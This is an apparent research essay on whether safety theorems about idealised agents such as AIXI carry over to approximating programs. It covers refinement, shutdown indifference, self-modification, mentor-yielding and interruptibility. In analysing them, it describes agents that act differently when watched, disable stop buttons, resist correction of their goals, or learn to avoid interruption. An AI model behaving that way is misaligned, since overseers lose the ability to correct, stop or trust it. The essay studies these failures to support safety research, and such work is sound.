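The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. But its caution lowered its reward in safe worlds. Pulling the worse lever there adds 0.4 to regret each cycle, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 such pulls. The agent learned which lever gave more reward, then avoided that lever in case it was a trap.

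This program computes the maximin policy for a short list of hypotheses that its designers wrote, limited only by its grid of policies. Like Katayama's UCAI, it implements a smaller ideal instead of approximating a universal one. Aryal and colleagues note that extending it to large hypothesis classes, continuous states, and planning over several steps remains an open problem. They also report that its regret bounds are still linear, so the bounds don't guarantee that average regret per cycle will ever fall.

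## Which kinds of safety property each notion preserves

Whether a safety theorem about an ideal agent carries over to a program that approximates it depends on the form of the property as well as the size of the error. A tiny error can make "the agent never opens the valve" false but barely affect "the agent opens the valve within 1,000 cycles with probability at most 0.01".

### Properties of one run and of many

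A run is the endless sequence of actions and percepts that an agent and its environment produce together. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of runs. A program has the property if all its runs are in the set.

A run that violates a safety property does so by some finite point, and nothing later can undo the violation. "The agent never opens the valve" is a safety property. So is "the agent shuts down within ten cycles of a stop command", because an agent still running in the eleventh cycle has violated it.

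By contrast, any finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies a liveness property, such as "the agent eventually shuts down after a stop command." A log of a million cycles without a shutdown doesn't refute this property, because the agent might shut down in the next cycle. In verification it doesn't count as a safety property, although people would ordinarily call it a safety feature.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of single runs combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the agent eventually shuts down, and doesn't open the valve before then" combines a ban on opening the valve early with a requirement to shut down at some point.

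Other claims are about many runs at once. Some limit the probability that harm occurs before a deadline, such as at most 0.01 within 1,000 cycles. Others set a bound on an expected value, such as an average discounted reward of at least 0.8. Long-run properties have no deadline, as in "the probability that the agent ever opens the valve is zero".

Other claims compare runs with one another. Suppose an agent operates for a year and nobody tells it to stop. The claim that it would not have resisted a command to stop compares that year with runs in which somebody gave the command, so the year's log is not enough to verify or refute it. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls a property of a set of runs a hyperproperty. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) gives information flow, knowledge and robustness as requirements of this kind. Requirements on probabilities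 and averages over runs are hyperproperties too, but small errors affect them differently, so it helps to treat them separately.

### Why safety carries over to the limit but not back

If the programs φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … converge to an ideal policy π on each history, and none of them ever opens the valve in any environment, then π never opens it either.

1. Suppose, for contradiction, that π opens the valve in cycle 50 of some run.
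2. By then π has acted after 50 histories, each with its own settling time. Choose a k at least as large as all 50 settling times.
3. Given the same percepts, φₖ takes the same 50 actions as π, so it also opens the valve in cycle 50.
4. But φₖ never opens the valve, which is a contradiction.

The argument works for every safety property, because every violation happens within finitely many cycles. Alpern and Schneider express this in terms of topology, crediting Plotkin with the idea. If we count two runs as close when they agree for many cycles from the start, the safety properties are exactly the closed sets, which contain all their limits, and the liveness properties are exactly the dense sets, which contain runs arbitrarily close to every run.

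Engineers need to go from a safe ideal to a safe program, which is harder. Suppose φₖ waits for k cycles and then opens the valve. After any given history, φₖ waits if k is large enough, so the limit policy waits forever and is safe. But every φₖ eventually opens the valve in every environment.

The same failure occurs in a more natural family of approximations. Suppose that in each cycle the agent sees the text of a program p and may open a valve. Opening it is harmless if p runs forever and causes a flood if p ever halts. The ideal agent opens the valve only if p runs forever. Its approximation φₖ runs p for k steps and opens the valve if p has not halted. With k = 1,000, it causes a flood if p halts at step 1,001. For every k, some program halts only after more than k steps, so every φₖ causes a flood in some environment.

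If opening the valve were harmless exactly when p halts, φₖ could open it only after detecting that p had halted. It would then leave some harmless valves closed but never open a harmful one, so every approximation would be safe. Convergence therefore preserves safety if all the errors are overly cautious, but a designer has to prove separately that they are.

In general, only safety up to a fixed number of cycles carries over from the ideal agent. If there are finitely many actions and percepts, some k exceeds the settling time of every history of up to 100 cycles, though no general method can compute it. From that k on, φₖ is as safe as π for the first 100 cycles in every environment, but this guarantee doesn't cover cycle 101.

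Some liveness properties carry over better. Suppose π always shuts down eventually, whatever percepts it receives, and each cycle has finitely many possible percepts. Then π always shuts down by some fixed cycle D. Otherwise π would still be running after arbitrarily long percept sequences. We could then choose percepts one at a time, always keeping infinitely many of these sequences as possible continuations, and build an endless sequence on which π never shuts down. If φₖ agrees with π for the first D cycles, it also always shuts down by cycle D. But "the agent answers every request" has no such deadline, so φₖ could answer requests for k cycles and ignore every request after that.

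Learning theory has a similar boundary. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) studies goals written in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what always or eventually happens. It proves that an algorithm can learn to pursue such a goal efficiently in every environment if and only if a fixed number of cycles is enough to determine whether the agent achieved it. Goals that say "never" are difficult because a rare failure may not show up in trials. Suppose two actions look harmless in a million trials each, but one causes a leak with probability one in a billion and the other never does. An agent that repeats the risky action forever will almost certainly cause a leak.

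### Deadlines, averages and the long run

An error of at most d per cycle in the action probabilities changes the probability of any event within T cycles by at most T · d. With a discount factor γ, the same error changes the expected discounted value by at most d/(1 − γ), which is 0.001 when d is one in a million and γ is 0.999.

Approximation in the limit also preserves expected value, at least from the start of the run. With a discount factor of 0.9, once φₖ agrees with π for the first 44 cycles, their expected values at the start differ by at most 0.01.

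An arbitrarily small error in each cycle can change the probability of a long-run event from 0 to 1. Suppose the ideal never opens a valve, while the program opens it with probability one in a million in each cycle. The program opens the valve within ten million cycles with probability 99.995 per cent, and eventually opens it with probability 1. Halving the error roughly doubles the expected wait but leaves the long-run probability at 1.

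*The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes the same effect in models whose states change with fixed probabilities. If we add a small error to every transition, including those that were impossible, the system can move from any state to any other. Every policy then reaches the target state with probability 1, so this probability no longer distinguishes between policies, whether the target is a goal or a disaster.

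*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a condition that prevents such jumps. Long-run values change continuously if small errors can change transition probabilities but not which transitions are possible. Suppose a robot on a ledge has a 0.001 chance of reaching safety and a 0.001 chance of falling in each cycle, and otherwise stays where it is. It eventually falls with probability 1/2. If an error raises its chance of falling in each cycle to 0.0011, the probability that it eventually falls rises only to about 0.524.

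The condition is hard for an approximation of a deterministic agent to meet. The ideal gives every action except one a probability of exactly zero, so any error in the approximation's probabilities allows an action the ideal would never take. The long-run theorem may still hold if the extra actions are harmless or the agent is sure to finish its task soon, but that needs a proof.

### How exact refinement can lose a property

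Hyperproperties can fail even when a program refines its specification exactly. Suppose a specification lets an agent either inspect a boiler or skip the inspection in each cycle, and these options are the same whether or not anybody is watching. A program that inspects the boiler when somebody is watching and skips the inspection otherwise refines this specification, because the specification allows each of its runs, but the program's actions depend entirely on whether it is being watched.

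Computer-security researchers call this the refinement paradox. In Clarkson and Schneider's version, a system may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so an observer can't learn the secret from the set of possible outputs. A program that always outputs the secret refines this system but reveals the secret. Refinement can also break a limit on an average. Suppose a specification allows response times of 0.2 and 1.4 seconds, which have a mean of 0.8 seconds. A program that always takes 1.4 seconds refines the specification but violates a requirement that the mean be at most 1 second.

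Clarkson and Schneider identify the hyperproperties that refinement preserves as the subset-closed ones. A hyperproperty is subset-closed if, whenever a set of runs has it, every subset does too. One example is the requirement that any two runs differing only in whether somebody is watching contain the same actions, since removing runs cannot create a mismatched pair. Refinement can violate the requirement that for every run with somebody watching, some run with nobody watching contains the same actions, because it can remove the matching run and keep the watched one.

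A designer can therefore use the stronger requirement, but this leaves less slack in the specification. The boiler specification doesn't meet the requirement, because it allows two matching situations to have different outcomes. To meet it, the specification would have to fix when the agent inspects the boiler, regardless of whether anyone is watching.

The stronger requirement is also easier to check. We can run two copies of the agent, one watched and one unwatched, and look for a cycle in which their actions differ. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if k finite runs are enough to expose any violation of a hyperproperty, we can turn it into an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system. The argument about limits then applies to the copies, so if every approximation acts the same whether or not it is watched, the limit does too. The converse doesn't hold, because an ideal that acts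 the same in both cases can have approximations that act differently when watched.

Exact refinement preserves the property that an agent never resists a stop command if the specification requires compliance after every history that ends in such a command. The program must then comply in every environment, including those where someone gives a stop command that was not given in the actual run. A bound on the average error guarantees much less. If the ideal's runs include a stop command with probability one in a million, a program can resist every stop command and still act differently from the ideal in only one run in a million.

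The paradox can arise for AIXI because its definition allows any of the best actions after each history, independently of what is chosen after other histories. If inspecting and skipping always have equal value, a program can choose between them according to whether anyone is watching and still refine AIXI exactly.

The problem also arises in practical software. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) gives an example using a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. One thread adds 0 and another adds 1. Each then removes an item, while a third thread adds 2 and reads a secret bit. In the specification, each removal is instantaneous, and no way of scheduling the threads can guarantee that the item the first thread removes equals the secret.

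In a published implementation, a thread removes an item in two main steps. It records how many items there are, then fetches the top remaining one among them. A scheduler can have 0 added before 1, pause both removals between these steps, and let the third thread read the secret. If the secret is 1, the scheduler lets the first thread fetch first, and it gets 1. If the secret is 0, the second thread fetches first and takes the 1, which leaves 0 for the first thread. The first thread's item therefore reveals the secret, even though the implementation refines the specification.

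Attiya and Enea fix this with a stronger relation. For each way of scheduling the implementation, some way of settling the specification's choices must produce the same observations. They prove that this relation preserves hyperproperties and is equivalent to the existence of a forward simulation. It helps only if the hyperproperty holds however the scheduler settles the specification's choices, so it would not help with the boiler specification.

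Morgan (2007), in *The Shadow Knows*, instead forbids refinements that let an observer learn more about hidden data. The method tracks the set of values that a hidden variable could still have, and a refinement may not make this set smaller. For example, if the variable could be 0, 1, 2 or 3 and the program reveals whether it is even, two values remain possible. The drawback is that Morgan has to assume a stronger observer, who sees which steps the program takes and remembers every visible value, so a program that shows a secret and immediately erases it has still revealed it.

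Morgan's method is for sequential programs. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) notes that sequential techniques can miss leaks in concurrent systems, because they ignore the intermediate steps that other threads can observe.

*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) suggests that "paradox" may be too strong a word. Refinement preserves the properties that a specification describes, and nobody should expect it to preserve properties of the specification itself. This points to a simple remedy for agents, which is to specify allowed policies instead of allowed runs. The specification's author can then leave out every policy that acts differently when somebody is watching, and no program that refines the specification will behave that way.

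### Properties that depend on a tie

Suppose designers want an agent that neither prevents its own shutdown nor causes it. They set the rewards so that disabling the stop button, pressing it and leaving it alone have exactly the same value. They also add a rule that the agent breaks ties by leaving the button alone, so the ideal agent never touches it.

Suppose each option is worth 0.7, but a program estimates the value of disabling the button as 0.7000001. The program disables it with certainty. Reducing the error to 10⁻²⁰ makes no difference if the error still favours disabling. An epsilon-optimal specification allows this behaviour for every positive ε, because disabling the button loses no value.

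If leaving the button alone were worth 0.70 and the alternatives 0.65, the program would choose correctly as long as each estimate was off by less than 0.025. In general, with a margin of g, the choice is correct if each error is below g/2. Exact indifference has a margin of zero, so even a tiny error can decide the choice, and repeated decisions make it more likely that the program eventually disables the button. If the program chooses only between disabling the button and leaving it alone, and independent errors in each cycle favour each option half the time, the chance that the button still works after ten cycles is 1/1,024.

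Exact indifference also carries over from approximations to the ideal, but not necessarily in the other direction. If every agent in a sequence gives two options exactly equal values, and those values converge, the limits are also equal. However, every indifferent agent can be approximated arbitrarily closely by agents that slightly prefer to disable the button.

Designers could create a margin, but it has to deter the agent from both pressing and disabling the shutdown button. A bonus for being shut down deters disabling but gives the agent a reason to press the button, and a penalty does the reverse. Penalising both would work if the designers can recognise every action that amounts to one or the other. Exact indifference was attractive because it seemed to make that unnecessary.

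The program could instead leave the button alone unless another action's estimated value is higher by more than δ. This restores the intended behaviour if every estimate is within δ/2 of the true value, but a program approximating AIXI has no computable bound on its errors.

### The random oracle

Cryptographers have studied a similar gap between an ideal and running code since the 1990s. A hash function turns a message into a short string that looks random, often 256 bits long. A random oracle is an idealised hash function that gives each new message an independent random answer, and repeats that answer if the message comes up again. Even for 256-bit messages, its full table would have 2²⁵⁶ entries, and no usable program could compute a typical random table of that size.

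In *Random Oracles are Practical*, Bellare and Rogaway (1993) proposed proving a protocol secure with a random oracle, then replacing the oracle with a suitable hash function. They argued that this would bridge theory and practice and lead to much more efficient protocols. But a proof about the oracle may use properties that no published function has.

In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (1998), Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi constructed signature and encryption schemes that are secure with the oracle but insecure when any efficient function replaces it. The signature scheme starts from an ordinary secure one, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign messages.

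Suppose engineers plan to replace the oracle O with a particular function f. We add a rule that the scheme reveals its secret key if it receives a message m for which O(m) = f(m). If O is a random oracle with 256-bit answers, each new message satisfies this condition with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so an attacker who makes 2⁸⁰ attempts succeeds with probability at most 2⁻¹⁷⁶. But once the engineers replace O with f, every message satisfies the condition and reveals the key.

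This scheme fails only for f. Canetti and colleagues constructed a single scheme that fails for every replacement. It treats the message as a program, runs it on the message, and reveals the key if the result equals the oracle's output for that message. With a random oracle, the two almost never match. But if engineers replace the oracle with any published function, an attacker can send that function's description as the message, and the outputs always match.

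The program in the message may take longer to run than the scheme can allow. Canetti and colleagues therefore have the attacker include a short proof that the answers match, which the scheme can check quickly.

The construction resembles the environment μ, which runs a policy's code and rewards only deviations from it. Both rely on a program having a description that something else can run. The theorem is true of the ideal but false of every implementation, so the failure is not a small loss of security that a better hash function could reduce.

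Canetti and colleagues call these schemes "unnatural" and don't suggest that published schemes have the same flaw, although their technique can modify practically any scheme to have it. They disagreed so strongly about the implications that each wrote a separate conclusion. Canetti considered the random oracle a bad abstraction for analysing security. Goldreich thought it could serve at most as a sanity check that exposes some bad designs but doesn't show that the others are good. Halevi considered it a useful engineering tool and preferred standards with random-oracle proofs to standards without them. He suggested that the schemes in use may share some unidentified feature that lets their proofs carry over to real hash functions.

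Koblitz and Menezes (2015) defend random oracles more strongly in *The random oracle model*. They find no evidence that needing a random oracle in its proof makes a protocol weak in practice. They also give examples of protocols designed to avoid random oracles that had weaknesses the originals lacked.

More recent attacks target the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which uses a hash function to turn an interactive identification protocol into a signature scheme. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, describes one such attack as exciting in theory, because it applies to slightly less contrived cases, but unlikely to lead to practical attacks.

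Much of this defence relies on experience, since cryptographers have spent decades trying to break deployed protocols. Approximations of ideal agents have no comparable record, and their designers may not have an equally precise definition of failure. In the discussion of *Modeling versus Implementation*, Kosoy speculates that one might prove an agent safe when a random or pseudorandom oracle replaces an unproven heuristic. The same caution applies to this suggestion, and Kosoy regards such a proof as evidence of robustness, not a guarantee about the heuristic.

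Canetti and colleagues also report a positive result by Nissim. Suppose designers specify in advance an easily checked relation between inputs and outputs, and an attacker must not be able to find a pair that satisfies it. If such pairs are hard to find with a random oracle and the inputs have a limited length, designers can publish a list of random strings and define the function's output as the first string on the list that doesn't satisfy the relation with the input. With a long enough list, an attacker has almost no chance of finding a forbidden pair. Designers can therefore sometimes build a function that has one specific property, even though no function can replace the random oracle in every proof.

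### Properties and approximations compared

The table assumes that somebody has proved the property in the left column for the ideal agent. For exact refinement, the proof must cover everything the specification allows. The error bounds d and ε hold after every history. T is a number of cycles, γ is the discount factor, and g is the loss in value from a forbidden action. No program has a usefully small d for AIXI, so the third column matters mainly for simpler ideals. The last column describes a program at some late stage.

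| Property of the ideal | Exact refinement | Action probabilities within d | Value within ε | Limit or growing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never takes a forbidden action | Kept | Violated within T cycles with probability at most T · d | Kept by deterministic programs if g is at least ε | Kept up to a fixed depth |
| Eventually shuts down | Kept | Kept approximately if there is a deadline | Can fail if never shutting down costs less than ε | Kept if shutdown is certain and there are finitely many percepts |
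| Limited probability of harm by cycle T | Kept | Changes by at most T · d | Can fail if harm costs little | Approached |
| Expected value | Kept | Changes by at most d/(1 − γ) | Changes by less than ε | Approached from the start of the run |
| Zero probability of harm over an endless run | Kept | Can jump to 1 | Can jump to 1 | Can jump to 1 at every stage |
| Acts the same whether or not anyone is watching | Kept if the requirement is subset-closed | Probabilities over T cycles differ by at most 2T · d | Can fail when actions are nearly tied | Kept up to a fixed depth |
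| Leaves a button alone because of an exact tie | Kept only if the specification includes the tie-breaking rule | Violated within T cycles with probability at most T · d | Can fail for every positive ε | Can fail if the choice between tied actions never settles |

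## Three safety theorems followed from the ideal agent to its approximations

A safety theorem about an ideal agent often makes several claims, so a program that approximates the agent may satisfy only some of them. Researchers have proved such theorems for agents that can rewrite themselves, agents that hand control to a mentor, and agents that people can interrupt.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

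A robot that can edit files may be able to edit its own program. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this by giving every action two parts. One part affects the world, and the other sets the policy that will choose the next action. An agent leaves itself unchanged by selecting its current policy again. Changing the policy does not directly affect percepts or utility, so it matters only through the actions that follow.

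Whether such an agent is safe depends on how it values the future. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future by the utility function it will have then, so it does best by adopting a function that always returns 1. For example, a chess program of this kind might find a bug in its interface and use it to rewrite its goal instead of winning. An "ignorant" agent assumes that its present policy will keep determining its actions, even if it modifies that policy. Every modification looks equally good to it, so it may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent judges the future by its current utility function and predicts that a new policy will determine its later actions.

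The theorem is about realistic agents. Write Q₁(h, a) for the value of action a after history h, judged by the original utility function. If the initial policy π₁ is optimal, and πₜ is the policy in force in cycle t, then

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

after every history h that the agent's own actions can produce. The agent may rewrite itself, but no later version acts worse than the original would have.

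The proof is by induction. Suppose the policy in cycle t acts optimally but names a successor that would act suboptimally after some percept. The successor loses value after that percept and gains none after any other. Since the agent gives every percept a positive probability, naming this successor has a strictly lower expected value than naming π₁, so an optimal policy wouldn't do it. The argument covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy does not modify itself.

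"Harmless" here means harmless according to the original utility function. If the designers got that function wrong and want to correct it, a realistic agent will resist, as Everitt and colleagues point out. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the board display that determines its reward.

AIXI's definition assumes that nothing it does can change how it will choose later, so it is not a realistic agent. We could define a realistic agent with AIXI's mixture as its beliefs, but the theorem requires some optimal policy to have a name. If the names are computer programs, which Everitt and colleagues call a natural choice, no optimal policy has a name, because no program computes an optimal policy. Any program the agent handed control to would eventually act suboptimally.

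For approximations, the important step in the proof is the strict inequality. An agent that is only nearly optimal may accept a slightly worse successor, which may accept a slightly worse one in turn. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, work out how far this can go. They don't rescale values, so with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, the most an agent can earn is 1/(1 − γ). If its initial policy is within ε of optimal at the start, its expected loss of future value in cycle t, compared with going back to the initial policy, is at most

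min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

This happens because later losses are discounted. A loss of δ from cycle t onwards counts as only γ^(t−1) · δ at the start, so a policy within ε of optimal can still lose up to ε/γ^(t−1) from then on.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, an agent can earn at most 10. The bound reaches 10 when 0.9^(t−1) falls to 0.001, at about cycle 67, and by then the agent may have lost everything it could have earned.

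Tětek and colleagues show that this can nearly happen. In their example, action 1 always earns 1 and action 0 always earns 0. Each policy in a long chain specifies the next as its successor. With these numbers, the first 66 policies take action 1 and all later ones take action 0, so the agent earns nothing from cycle 67 on. Discounted to the start, the lost rewards total 10 · 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, so the initial policy is within 0.01 of optimal.

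The initial policy π₁ in this example is within 0.01 of optimal after every history, because it always takes action 1 and hands over to a chain with 65 good policies left. If it couldn't rewrite itself, it would earn a reward of 1 in every cycle. Epsilon-optimality therefore limits the errors of the code that the engineers examined, but not those of the different code running by cycle 67.

A smaller ε gives little protection, because each tenfold reduction delays the collapse by only about 22 cycles. Keeping the bound at 0.01 in cycle 1,000 would require an ε of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸. More patient agents deteriorate more slowly. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound does not allow a total loss until about cycle 918.

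The bound is also an average over percepts, so the loss after a rare percept can be much larger and come much sooner. Suppose the first percept is a stop command with probability 0.001, and the agent names a successor that acts perfectly unless it receives this command. If the successor does receive it, it forfeits all later reward. That reward is worth 9 at the start, so the expected loss is 0.009, which an ε of 0.01 allows.

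Errors in what the agent knows have different effects. Tětek and colleagues consider agents that optimise perfectly but have a utility function that is wrong by up to ε in each cycle, or beliefs that are wrong by up to ε about each next percept. The table gives upper bounds on the loss of future value, out of a possible 10, when γ is 0.9 and each kind of error is 0.01.

| Cycle | Choices within ε of optimal at the start | Utility wrong by ε | Beliefs wrong by ε |
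|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| 23 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| 45 | 1.03 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| 67 | 10 | 0.20 | 1.65 |

Wrong beliefs can cause a larger loss at first, but the loss doesn't compound. An agent that optimises perfectly never chooses a successor it believes is worse, so every successor repeats the same mistake without adding new ones.

This suggests that an agent able to rewrite itself is safer if it optimizes exactly for a slightly wrong model than if it optimizes approximately for the right one. Katayama's UCAI optimizes exactly for a slightly wrong model, while MC-AIXI-CTW, which plans by sampling, makes errors in its choices as well as its beliefs. But the belief bound requires the error to stay below ε after every history. No program can keep its predictions that close to the Solomonoff prior's, so the bound doesn't cover a program meant to approximate AIXI.

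The theorem also covers only histories that the agent's own actions can produce. A later policy may act badly after other histories. This is harmless for an ideal agent, which never reaches them, but a program that makes one mistake might reach them.

Tětek and colleagues stress that their result describes a worst case, in which the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time and no operator corrects it. If the discount factor reflects what the designers really care about, the total loss is only ε. The danger arises when the designers care about the distant future but discount it to make planning manageable.

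One remedy is to require every policy in the chain to be within ε of optimal when it takes over, so that the loss never exceeds ε. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed self-improving agent, has a similar rule. It rewrites its code only after proving that the change raises expected utility. A designer could also restrict the agent to a short list of policies that people have verified.

### An agent that yields to a mentor

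*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a variant of AIXI that sometimes lets a mentor, a person or program that the designers trust, choose its action. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses may include rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent expects them to continue, so it has little to gain from trying anything new and could lose a great deal.

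In each cycle t, the agent calculates V*(ξ, h), the highest value attainable in its mixture. If this is −1 or less, a mentor acts. Otherwise, a mentor takes over for a short period with probability t^(−1/3), which is 0.1 in cycle 1,000 and 0.01 in cycle 1,000,000, so that the agent can learn from what the mentor does. The rest of the time, the agent takes the action with the highest value, as AIXI would.

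Suppose L is 1,000 and the agent gives a probability of 0.003 to the hypothesis that some action leads to a reward of −L forever. The action is worth at most 0.997 − 3, or about −2. The agent will avoid it, and if every action is worth −1 or less, a mentor decides. With L = 100, the same action could be worth about 0.7, and the agent might take it.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do at least as well as its best mentor. The number of cycles in which it falls short by more than a small margin grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of cycles so far, so these cycles become a vanishing fraction of the total. They also prove that the value falls to −1 or less at most

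L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

times on average over the agent's whole life, where w is the prior weight of the true environment. With L = 1,000, γ = 0.9 and w = 2^(−100), that is about 690,000 times.

With the same numbers and one mentor, the performance guarantee is uninformative until about 2 × 10²⁵ cycles. Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the total over T cycles can't exceed T, and before then the bound is larger than T. The agent may do much better than the bound.

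The safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. An event E is any property of the history and the latest action that a program can check, such as "the agent has just opened the valve". Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that checks it. There is a constant C, depending only on the universal machine, such that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the agent never causes E on its own initiative until a mentor has caused it. If the mentors never cause E, it never happens.

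The proof relies on AIXI's mixture being broad enough to include, for every such E, environments that match the agent's experience until E happens and then give a reward of −L forever. Nothing the agent observes before E is evidence against these environments, so they keep a share of its belief of 2^(−K(E)), up to a constant factor. When L is large enough, the penalty weighted by this share makes the value of causing E −1 or less. The theorem covers every sufficiently simple event, so the designers don't need to list the ones they fear.

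However, the required L grows very quickly with K(E). If a program needs 10,000 bits to recognise an open valve in raw camera data, L must be at least about 10^3010. The L of 1,000 in the example covers only events with K(E) + C below 10 bits. The protection also wears off as E recurs. If L is 100 times the required minimum, only mentors can cause the first nine occurrences of E, but the agent may cause the tenth.

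### What a program would have to supply

The agent is defined to take the best action, but the proof of the safety theorem requires only that it never take an action worth −1 or less. A program that always lets a mentor act therefore satisfies the theorem exactly and matches the mentor's performance, but it never acts without help. To act without help most of the time, it would have to establish that an action's value is above −1, and this value is uncomputable.

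If a program's estimates were always within δ of the true values, it could satisfy the safety theorem unchanged by acting only when an estimate was above −1 + δ and yielding otherwise. With δ = 0.1, it might yield when the true value was as high as −0.8, and by the same proof the bound on how often it yields would rise by 25 per cent. Even without the margin, the guarantee would barely weaken, since raising L by about 5 per cent would offset the error. The threshold therefore tolerates small errors, unlike a shutdown button that depends on an exact tie.

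Keeping the error to 0.1 is difficult on a scale that runs from −L to 1. With L = 1,000, overlooking environments to which the agent assigns a total probability of 0.002 can raise an estimate by 2. The theorem relies on the environments most likely to be missing, since in them disaster follows something that has never happened. A program that plans by sampling, as MC-AIXI-CTW does, could easily miss a disaster this unlikely even if its model included it. A designer who leaves such environments out of the model to save computing time removes the theorem's protection entirely.

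A program could instead act only when it has proved a lower bound above −1. This would be safe, but the program would soon leave every decision to its mentors, because the general lower bounds for AIXI's mixture become useless after a long history, as they did for the guard program.

More time doesn't reliably solve the problem. Ebtekar and Cohen note that an agent's confidence in a statement like "no future reward will be negative" may grow more slowly than any computable function. The agent can't rule out the hypothesis that rewards will turn negative when some program halts, and some short programs run for an extremely long time before halting.

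The agent's confidence about the near future has a better guarantee. In each cycle, the agent assigns some probability to the next reward being negative or missing. The expected sum of these probabilities over its whole life is at most ln(1/w), or about 69 when w is 2^(−100). This is why the ideal agent rarely yields for safety. But because the bound limits only the total, an agent that yields rarely in its first million cycles may yield often much later, and no test of those early cycles can rule this out.

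Ebtekar and Cohen discuss several other limitations. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may be unable to achieve anything that its mentors can't. The mentors must avoid harm even when they take over in situations that they didn't create. The agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. Building one would be another form of self-modification, and the theorem helps only if it is a simple enough event.

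### A pessimistic agent that a program can approximate

An earlier design is closer to something a program can run. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that takes its most probable environments until their combined probability reaches β, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value among them. It asks a mentor for help if that value is 0, or if following the mentor looks sufficiently better.

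They limit the hypotheses to environments that a program can simulate within stated bounds on time and memory, and assume that the true environment is one of them. Let E be an event that a program can recognise within similar limits, and let μ_E be the environment that matches the true one until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The probability that the agent ever causes E before E has happened is at most

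(1 − β)/w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of μ_E. The proof resembles the one for the golden handcuffs. As long as μ_E is among the environments the agent considers, causing E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent prefers any action with a positive value or asks the mentor.

When w(μ_E) is 2^(−100), β has to be within 8 × 10⁻³³ of 1 to keep the probability below 1 per cent. The weight of μ_E depends on the true environment's complexity as well as on E, whereas the L required by Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem depends only on E, which they count as an advantage. Cohen and Hutter anticipate this kind of worry and suggest a period in which the mentor takes every action, so that the agent would start with a much larger weight on the true environment.

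Cohen and Hutter's narrower set of hypotheses removes the main obstacle to approximating the agent. Every hypothesis produces its next percept within a known time, and the prior weights are known too. A program can therefore bound the posterior weight of the hypotheses it hasn't examined, and so determine when it has examined enough. Programs that approximate AIXI can't determine this. Their algorithm comes within ε of the ideal policy for any ε > 0.

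A program can be within ε of the ideal and still violate the theorem. If the best action has a worst-case value of 0.004 and causing E has a value of 0, a program with ε = 0.01 may cause E. The published algorithm avoids this because its only approximation in planning is to stop looking ahead after a fixed number of cycles. Since μ_E gives no reward after E, causing E is still worth exactly 0 in the shortened calculation. The algorithm asks the mentor when every action is worth 0 and otherwise takes the action with the highest value, so it never causes E while μ_E is under consideration. This argument would no longer hold if random sampling replaced the exact calculation.

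This agent therefore comes closer than the others to having a safety theorem that still holds when the agent is implemented, but the code would be far too slow to use. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01, two actions and two percepts, it has to examine 4⁴⁴, or about 3 × 10²⁶, possible futures before each action, for each environment it considers. The performance results are also weaker. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help goes to zero, but they give no rate for either.

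### Agents that people can interrupt

A learning agent may come to avoid interruption because interruptions reduce its reward. Suppose a delivery cart can take a short route that earns a reward of 1 per trip or a long route that earns 0.6. Operators interrupt half its trips on the short route and none on the long route, and an interrupted trip earns nothing. If the cart includes interrupted trips in its average, it learns to expect 0.5 from the short route and switches to the long one.

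*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines a property that excludes this. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if the policy it learns after arbitrarily many cycles is as good as the one it would have learned without interruptions. Such an agent doesn't learn to prevent or seek interruptions. According to *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017), the method is to update after an interruption as if the agent had received exactly the reward it expected. Interrupted trips then leave the cart's estimate unchanged, uninterrupted trips move it towards 1, and the cart eventually prefers the short route.

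Q-learning, an ordinary learning algorithm, estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available action will follow, even if an operator forces a different one. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that actually follows, so interruptions distort its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

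They also prove that even ideal, uncomputable agents can be made safely interruptible in every deterministic computable environment. It helps that in a deterministic environment one wrong prediction permanently rules out a hypothesis, whether the agent or an operator chose the action. Interruptions therefore never mislead an agent about how its environment works, although they can prevent it from trying some actions.

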